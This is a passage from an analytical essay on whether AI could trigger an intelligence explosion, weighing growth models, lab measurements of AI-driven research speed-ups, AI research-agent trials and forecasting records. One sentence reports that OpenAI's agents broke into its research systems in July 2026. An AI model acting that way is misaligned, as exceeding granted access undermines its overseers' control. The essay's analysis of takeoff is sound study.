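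Ord thinks AI progress could plausibly go through four phases. At first, human researchers produce steady exponential growth. Growth then accelerates as AI shortens the loop from human to machine speed. Once the loop can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, growth levels off as AI approaches some limit, which may be well below the limits of intelligence itself.

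This counts against a literal singularity but gives little reason to worry less about a fast takeoff. If AI made research ten times as fast and nothing else changed, each year would bring ten years of progress, which Ord considers dangerous enough. Long training runs would also slow the seven-month burst described above, although a laboratory might combine several doublings of efficiency in one new model.

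### Thorstad's challenge to the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that its proponents rely on growth assumptions they have not justified, and that such an extraordinary claim needs unusually strong evidence. He also gives several reasons to expect the opposite. Good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up an entire process, and physical resources run out. Large increases in computing power have also often brought only modest gains in what computers can do.

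Chess is a standard example of that last point. For decades, hardware became exponentially faster, but this raised the ratings of chess programs by roughly the same number of points each year. A sceptical post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) applies this pattern to AI design. If the rate of improvement grew only with the logarithm of intelligence, self-improvement would make intelligence grow only slightly faster than linearly.

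Ord shows that this evidence depends on the scale used to measure skill. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and a player who gains 400 points has ten times better odds against the same opponent. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Neither scale is obviously right, and neither measures how much a better AI speeds up research, which the argument depends on.

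Thorstad's complaint about missing evidence is harder to answer. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad objects that this would have to remain true through many rounds of improvement, which observations of humans can't establish. Ord's mathematics supports this objection, because measurements over a limited range can't show whether growth will continue far beyond it. Researchers have tried to supply the missing evidence by estimating *r*. This lets them measure diminishing returns instead of only citing them as a general reason for doubt, but so far the measurements are too weak to meet Thorstad's standard.

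However, Thorstad argues against something more extreme than an intelligence explosion defined as years of progress within months. A person could accept his whole argument and still expect a year or two of progress at ten times the normal speed. Expert opinion has also shifted. Eric Horvitz helped write up an expert panel's scepticism about these ideas in 2012, and in 2026 he was one of Chan's co-authors.

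### Naam's argument that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself but sees no sign of runaway acceleration. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that laboratories need exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI, just to keep up the current pace. If so, AI that makes researchers more productive may only be compensating for the growing difficulty of the work.

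His point about resources is probably his strongest. AI has improved quickly while companies bought several times more computing power every year, and a software explosion would have to happen without that growth. The OpenAI calculation above gives this view some support, since efficiency grew no faster than the company's inputs.

Naam's figure of 5 to 10 is much less secure. He cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues in his own chart, but they found a much smaller gap. They measured AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. For acceleration to sustain itself, a one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since coding agents arrived is 9%, so the loop would need to be about 1.7 times stronger. They agree with Naam that the loop isn't self-sustaining now, but they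 think it has been getting stronger.

Both figures describe a period in which people still do much of the research, while *r* applies once AI does all of it. We would expect a weak loop before full automation whether or not an explosion follows. A loop that stayed weak as AI took over most of the work would be much better evidence for Naam's view.

Naam still expects extremely rapid progress. He notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published the essay, is undecided about an explosion but thinks AI in 2040 will "look godlike" either way. Two months later, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) wrote that he increasingly doubted that AI safety discussions should centre on this question.

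### Experiments that could settle the main parameters

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have got most of what they can from theory and old data, and recommend experiments. A laboratory could, for example, randomly give some research teams more computing power than others and compare what they discover. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to measure σ. The table lists the most useful tests, with the result that would make a fast takeoff more likely:

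| Unknown | Test | Result that favours a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Whether labour can replace computing (σ) | Give research teams different computing budgets at random | Teams with small budgets discover nearly as much |
| Whether experiments must grow with frontier runs | Develop methods on small models, then try them on much larger ones | The ranking of the methods stays the same |
| How much progress comes from data | Train old and new algorithms on both old and new data | New algorithms bring most of the gain, or AI can produce the better data itself |
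| How much a larger workforce helps (λ) | Give the same project to AI teams of different sizes with equal computing budgets | Larger teams make much faster progress |
| How short the loop can get | Record the time from one generation of models to the next | The time keeps falling as AI does more of the work |

The most important of these may be the test of whether small experiments can replace large ones, because the dispute about compute depends on the answer. It is also among the most expensive, since it requires training runs at frontier scale. Very few organisations can afford it, and most of them are companies with a stake in the result.

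Company records would help in the meantime. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI for research. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them wrote that the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. The two found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

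## Checking the argument against measurements from AI laboratories

The growth models depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, and in 2026 the frontier laboratories began to publish some of the relevant numbers. Each kind of measurement leaves something out:

| Measurement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| AI's share of the code | Whether the code is any good, and all the research work that isn't coding |
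| Share of research tasks that AI completes unaided | Work that nobody gave to an AI, and the time people spend checking the results |
| How much faster individual researchers work | Whether the whole project finishes sooner |
| How quickly new models improve | The cause of the improvement, and skills that the tests don't cover |

Of the four measurements, the pace of improvement comes closest to what people mean by an intelligence explosion. It is also the hardest to interpret, so the other three are still useful.

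### Code and completed tasks

By May 2026 Claude had written 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, according to Salvaggio. In *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warned that the eightfold increase was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because line counts measure quantity and not quality.

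Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much more research eight times the code would produce. Assuming that each line was as useful as before, all the models in Kwa (2026) implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. For example, if coding and the rest of the job matter equally, and more of one can partly make up for less of the other, the simplest formula gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. But if AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, eight times as many lines are equivalent to only about 2.7 times as much code, and the same formula gives 1.6. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with the conclusion.

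OpenAI has measured completed work more directly. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, reports that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks handed to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

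The 46% is the agents' success rate on tasks that researchers delegated, not on all research work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) includes this condition in its summary. Researchers choose what to delegate, which can bias the trend in either direction. The success rate understates the agents' progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstates it if they learn to pick tasks that suit the agents.

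OpenAI published an earlier report in September under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company cautioned that it had acquired much more computing power over the same period, so the agents may not explain the whole increase.

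### The arithmetic of partial automation

Even if AI could do 46% of *all* the work instantly, research would be only about 1.9 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 54%. A project that used to take 100 days would take 54. If AI could do 90% of the work instantly, the project would take 10 days, which is ten times as fast.

In general, if AI does a share *p* of the work and is *s* times as fast as people, the whole project goes 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times as fast:

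| AI's share of all work | Speed-up if AI is instantaneous | Speed-up if AI is ten times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 1.9 times | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |

Most of the speed-up from automation comes late, when little work is left to automate. A laboratory could automate half its work and speed up only modestly, then automate most of the rest and speed up enormously. A small speed-up today is therefore weak evidence against a large one later. This also supports the sceptics, because a few tasks that are hard to automate are enough to prevent a large speed-up.

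Checking an agent's work also takes time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and checking each attempt takes half an hour. If the researcher does the task from scratch whenever the agent fails, the average time per task is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours. The researcher is then only about 1.4 times as fast, even on the tasks that the agent is supposed to handle.

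The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they may not. If experiments become almost effortless to set up, a team might run fifty of them instead of carefully choosing three. This could make research faster than the formula predicts, provided there are enough chips for the extra experiments.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the overall pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), Anthropic invited METR, which is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work. Salvaggio's description of the assessment as commissioned by Anthropic therefore shouldn't be read to mean that METR was paid. However, Anthropic gave METR free use of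 its models, and it controlled what METR could see and publish while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. Between mid-August and late October, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working inside Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They then looked at how quickly Anthropic's models had improved on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

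They estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In other words, Anthropic had made about two years' worth of earlier progress in one year. The result depends on some debatable choices:

- Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.
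- Unreleased models raised the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with normal progress before and after. The internal models don't fit that story.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that a multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. The team did not fully agree on this.

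This judgement covers only "well-specified tasks", which a computer or another model can grade. METR warned that progress on messier work might not have sped up as much. Salvaggio presses this point because developers now train models heavily on problems with checkable answers. A model can improve quickly at these without getting better at the other things it would need to do to improve itself.

Epoch AI's analysis of public models gives this objection some support. It found that progress had sped up on three measures but not on a fourth, based on a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of older data for WeirdML, so it could easily have missed a change. Outside testing may also become less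 informative. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration at Anthropic. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, though it thought other factors had probably contributed when progress first picked up in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the increase is about 0.7. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.2, so AI made progress roughly 1.6 times as fast.

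Outsiders have no good way to check the 80%. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and state which findings relied on redacted evidence. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter. The 80% deserves less weight than the 1.9, which at least comes with a range and a description of how METR got it.

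The assessment also showed that a company can understate its progress, which matters to anyone who suspects laboratories of exaggerating for investors. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

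Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the finding is more dramatic than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that researchers must have sped up far more than progress as a whole:

1. Models improve because algorithms get better and because companies use more computing power. If the two normally contribute equally and only algorithms speed up, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms normally contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3.
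2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the experiments don't speed up, the researchers' work must increase by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more work. Cotra's rough guess for today is 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits well, but self-reports are poor evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

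The tenfold figure is also hard to reconcile with the data on tasks. Researchers can be ten times as productive only if AI removes at least 90% of the time their work used to take, and OpenAI's agents finish fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic is a different company and an agent can save most of the time on a task even if a person has to step in once. But METR also understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

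Cotra's second step may make the estimate too high. If researchers' work counts for two-thirds of the discovery of algorithms instead of half, a 2.5-fold improvement needs about 4 times as much work, not 6. Nobody has measured this weight well, which is also why the dispute over experiments and computing power is so hard to resolve.

### Two research projects without human help

Tests with automatic scoring leave out much of what researchers do, such as deciding which evidence would answer a question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues wanted to test entire projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Other groups had submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but peer review is erratic. When NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many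 papers and mention only the one that got in.

Their solution, published in August 2026, was the "shadow evaluation". They chose two papers that were under review at NeurIPS but not yet public, and gave an AI agent the central question of each. The agent could not look up the answer, because nobody had published it. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would any conference submission. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, further credits for experiments and full access to the web.

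The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Originality was a lesser problem, with scores of 3 and 2 out of 4, and the agents' early ideas were close to those of the human authors. The agents then tested these ideas on small datasets, some of them invented, and treated the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours.

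The agents also had to send their drafts to AI reviewers. In dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the flaws that the authors later pointed out. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents finished with time left and spent less than half of their $3,000.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach to the question. The study also had no human comparison, and few people could write a good conference paper in six days on a subject that had taken the original authors months. But the agents stopped early, so a shortage of time doesn't explain the result. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using different software to run the agent, and saw nearly all the same failures. Companies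 have since released stronger models, and the team plans to test some of them.

This result is compatible with METR's. A researcher who looked at the agents' work on the first day could have told them to find a better dataset, which might have saved the project. AI that needs such advice every few hours can still make a laboratory much faster, but it can't run the laboratory alone, and the strongest forms of the intelligence explosion argument require something close to that.

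### Original ideas that a computer can check

AI's results in mathematics make it hard to maintain that AI never has original ideas. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard a standard logic problem is, which computer scientists had used to argue that many other problems are hard. Lance Fortnow (October 2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, notes that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic also published its own refutation, for which its model found the central algorithm with no human input.

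The models could not have copied these answers from their training data, because no one had found them before. The answers are strong evidence against the view that language models only recombine what people have already worked out. One sceptical student told Field and colleagues that nobody can reliably recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance. This matters much less in mathematics, because an AI can try thousands of approaches and a proof checker will reject every one that fails.

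The mathematicians had also chosen the questions. When an AI tries to settle a famous conjecture, it is already clear exactly what would count as success. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide what would count as a good answer, and they did this worst.

Some problems in AI research have answers that are easy to check, and others don't. Checking whether a training program runs faster is nearly as easy as checking a proof, and so is checking much of the work on algorithms. Whether a method that works on a small model will still work on one a thousand times larger can be tested in principle, but the test may take months and be very expensive. There may be no agreed test for whether a new model is honest or whether a research direction deserves another year. The results in mathematics are therefore good evidence that AI can make discoveries where answers are easy to check, and much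 weaker evidence about other problems. If most progress in AI comes from problems with quick, cheap checks, AI could speed it up enormously without acquiring good research judgement.

### Readings that would favour each side

Over the next year or two, the pace of capability progress will probably be the most informative measurement. Before the current figures existed, the small pilot survey in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined rapid acceleration as progress more than three times as fast as before. If Anthropic or another laboratory passed that threshold without a matching increase in computing power, that would support those who expect a fast takeoff. A pace that stayed near twice the old rate would be harder to interpret. By Cotra's reasoning, AI would have to contribute more and more just to maintain that pace. But a steady pace would count against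 the view that each gain makes the next one come sooner, and a fall towards the old rate would be stronger evidence against that view.

The pace of improvement is most informative when compared with the data on tasks. Suppose agents came to complete 90% of delegated tasks of every kind, including those that take people several days, and models still improved no faster than they do now. The sceptics would then have good evidence that the bottleneck is computing power or the decisions that people still make. If progress sped up with every increase in the agents' success rate, the bottleneck would look much less serious. Neither result alone would show whether *r* is above 1, since that threshold applies only once AI does all the research.

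Repeating the shadow evaluations with newer models would be cheap, and twenty papers would be far more convincing than two. The results would favour a fast takeoff if the original authors began to accept the agents' papers, especially if the agents had abandoned a failing approach and found a better one. If much stronger models still tested good ideas on poor data and stopped early, that would suggest that research judgement doesn't improve along with coding and mathematics. A clear acceleration on tests like WeirdML, which developers don't train for, would weaken the objection that only checkable skills are improving.

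A slowdown could also have causes unrelated to the limits of AI. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had broken into its research systems, and it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it improved security. Anyone reading a low figure as evidence of a bottleneck should first check whether the company had deliberately slowed down.

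## Comparing forecasting records

Since measurements can't yet settle the dispute, it helps to know who has predicted AI well so far. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. As Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, this made Tetlock wonder what "expert" meant. He then collected experts' forecasts and checked them against events, and his later tournaments identified the first superforecasters.

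Forecasters earn trust by giving high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. Suppose two forecasters seem equally reliable, and the first gives an event a 60% chance while the second gives it 20%. If the event happens, the first deserves 60 ÷ 20 = 3 times as much weight as the second. This number is the likelihood ratio, the probability the first forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability the second gave it. If the event doesn't happen, the ratio is 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5, so the second deserves twice as much weight as the first.

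### The Mathematical Olympiad forecasts

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which top school students try to solve six very hard problems, and about 8% of them win gold. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records forecasts about AI winning gold that Yudkowsky and Christiano made in November 2021, while arguing about takeoff speeds. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of gold by the end of 2025. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to raise his figure and, when he didn't, treated it as exactly 16%.

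Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's model had solved five of the Olympiad's six problems within the time limit. The model scored 35 out of 42 points, which the Olympiad's president confirmed was a gold-medal score, and Christiano conceded.

The likelihood ratio is 16 ÷ 8 = 2. To use it, turn the old probability into odds, double them and turn them back into a probability:

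| Chance that Yudkowsky's view of AI progress is the better guide | Odds before | Odds after | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 33% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

Someone who thought Yudkowsky was probably the worse guide should still think so, with less confidence.

If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 84 ÷ 92, or 0.91, and a person at 50% would have moved only to 48%. That small shift is fair, because Yudkowsky also thought gold was unlikely. But a successful long shot then has to be weighed together with the ones that failed. If he had made eight independent forecasts of this kind and only one had come true, the combined ratio would have been 2 × 0.91⁷, or about 1.06, which is almost no evidence.

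Even a ratio of 2 may be too high. One reader of Christiano's post thought 1.05 was more reasonable, since neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed. Yudkowsky also picked the subject because they disagreed strongly about it, so it isn't a fair sample of their forecasts.

The ratio also depends on which of Christiano's numbers is used. On the prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he recalled saying less than 4% before he looked at past problems and medal cutoffs. Scoring him at 4% would make the ratio 4. He also wrote that he would have said 10% if AI companies had been allowed to keep attempting the 2025 problems until the end of the year, a condition closer to what Yudkowsky had predicted. Scoring him at 10% would make the ratio 1.6.

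The medal was also partly luck. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems that AI solved were no harder than ones it could already do. The sixth was one of the three hardest since 2000, and no AI solved it. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four contests. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this, so there is no forecast to compare with Christiano's.

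### How the groups have done

The Forecasting Research Institute has a much larger set of forecasts. In 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease for a tournament on threats to humanity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its researchers scored the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results:

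| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Christiano lost to Yudkowsky with his 8%, but he did about as well as these experts and much better than the superforecasters.

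All four results came from AI improving faster than people expected, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Multiplying their ratios treats them as independent and gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. A person who had trusted both groups equally would then be more than 98% sure that the experts were the better guide to AI, which is far too confident. A single ratio of about 3, roughly the average, would move that person from 50% to 75%.

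Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts had also expected faster progress in climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. People who always expect rapid progress will look skilled in a field that is moving rapidly, so some of the experts' advantage on AI may come from this general optimism.

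Individuals in both groups also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. But they did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

A more recent comparison, Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews his own forecasts and those of several groups over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that what leaders promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months.

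| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
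| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | AI researchers, in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

On the first two questions, Todd's own forecasts were higher than most people's. He thinks he went wrong by placing his forecasts halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He also realized that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

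Todd's ranking is probably right for this period, and it matches the tournament results. But he chose the questions, some of his own early predictions were too informal to score precisely, and many of the results again reflect a single acceleration. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

"Almost everyone" also leaves out some people who did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people, most with some experience in AI, who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too low on two of the other four tests, slightly too high on one and nearly exact on the last. Their biggest mistake was expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, when the companies reached $30.4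 billion.

Which group forecasts best can change with the period and the subject. In 2016, AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a look back after ChatGPT appeared, judged their timing "just right". Superforecasters came closest on a question about their own work. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, they expected AI to beat top human forecasters by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI had probably drawn level with skilled forecasters by July 2026, so all three groups had again expected progress to be too slow.

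### Why a good record on AI progress says little about takeoff

Superforecasters have repeatedly expected AI milestones too late, which is a good reason to give less weight to their late dates for human-level AI. It would be a mistake to dismiss their doubts about catastrophe for the same reason, because their forecasting record bears most directly on dates.

If the most accurate forecasters in the tournament had also tended to see a high risk of catastrophe, or a low one, that would have been some evidence about the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy and risk estimates, but this is a weak test because only 38 questions had been answered and many had nothing to do with AI. Epoch AI similarly found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

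A forecaster can predict next year's AI test scores by extending a trend, but the trend may no longer apply once AI does the research itself. Test scores are also weak evidence about alignment or how governments would react.

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find something to bet on. They wanted an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he would lose badly if he was wrong, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days". Christiano was willing to bet on his prediction of a four-year doubling of world output, but Yudkowsky could win that bet only when the world was about to end, so he would have little time to use the winnings.

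Christiano said in advance that an Olympiad gold might raise his chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that AI progress depends more on engineering effort and less on a slow, smooth increase in scale. This would move his odds from 3:7 to 1:1, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. That seems like a lot for one contest, and in the same post he called it mainly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Someone else might think that gold was 12% likely if a fast takeoff was coming and 10% likely if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio would then be only 1.2, and a gold would raise a 20% belief in a fast takeoff to 23%.

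Forecasters may also be less accurate on unusual questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, raises this concern about AI forecasters, which now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions. It is still unclear how well they answer conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The same doubt applies to human forecasters. Most of the important questions about an intelligence explosion are conditional, and nobody has a forecasting record on them.

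### Misses, vague claims and shared mistakes

The most excited people have sometimes failed badly, though Todd's results could give the impression that they are always right. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five well-known predictions that its anonymous graders consider settled. The only hit was the Olympiad gold. The misses were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon be writing 90% of code.

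The site collects "the loudest public predictions", so it probably makes enthusiasts look like worse forecasters than they are. Grading predictions as hits or misses also doesn't show how far off they were. Amodei missed his date, but Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code by May 2026. A forecaster who had expected this in 2040 would have been much further off but would not appear on a list of failed predictions.

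Yudkowsky, the founder of the rationalist community, made some of the worst early misses. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, points out that he once predicted that nanotechnology would soon wipe out humanity, and that his own team could build human-level AI before 2010. These errors are serious because they concern the same kind of question as his current warnings and involve the same confidence in a dramatic outcome. But Garfinkel described his examples as cherry-picked, and Yudkowsky was very young when he made the nanotechnology prediction. Old predictions are the weakest evidence of how a person thinks now, even though they are the easiest to grade.

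Supporters can cherry-pick as well. Yudkowsky has claimed that events since his 2008 debate with Hanson have fit his views better than Hanson's. He can point to how much AI has achieved since then, but Hanson can respond that no single project has pulled far ahead of the others. Neither wrote down enough probabilities to settle whose forecasts were better.

Many predictions are too vague to score. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts, includes Anthony Aguirre's warning that humanity had "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines. It is hard to say what would prove this wrong. The journalist Kevin Roose predicted that a company would claim to have created artificial general intelligence, probably in 2026 or 2027. This can be checked, but a company could make that claim without having built it, so even a correct forecast would reveal little about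 AI itself.

People also tend to be too sure of their forecasts. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question.

Finally, members of a community tend to be right or wrong together. If ten people learned to think about AI from the same essays and all predict the same event correctly, together they deserve about as much credit as one person would. Garfinkel worried about cascades of deference, in which newcomers adopt a well-known person's view and others then treat the newcomers' agreement as further evidence. Groups other than rationalists also have correlated views. Superforecasters tend to expect slow change, which is probably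 why so many of them underestimated AI at once, and employees of one company see the same internal results.

### A procedure for scoring a source

1. Collect the person's or group's dated predictions from the original posts, papers or recordings. Don't start from a list that they, their fans or their critics have put together.
2. Set aside predictions that have no deadline or no observable result, and note how many there are. Someone who makes mostly vague predictions has a weak record even if none of them has failed.
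3. Write down the probability given for each remaining prediction. If there is only a word such as "likely", try a low and a high number and see whether the result changes.
4. Find a rival forecast made at about the same time, or use a simple extension of the trend.
5. Divide the source's probability for what happened by the rival's. If the event didn't happen, use the probabilities that it wouldn't.
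6. Put predictions that depended on the same development into one group, and use a typical ratio for the group instead of multiplying them all. Then multiply the ratios of the separate groups.
7. Use the result to decide how far to trust the source on *similar* questions. For takeoff or catastrophe, ask how likely the same events would have been if the source's view of that question were true, and how likely if it were false. If the two numbers are nearly equal, the record should hardly change the estimate.

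## Judging the case for a small dedicated safety team

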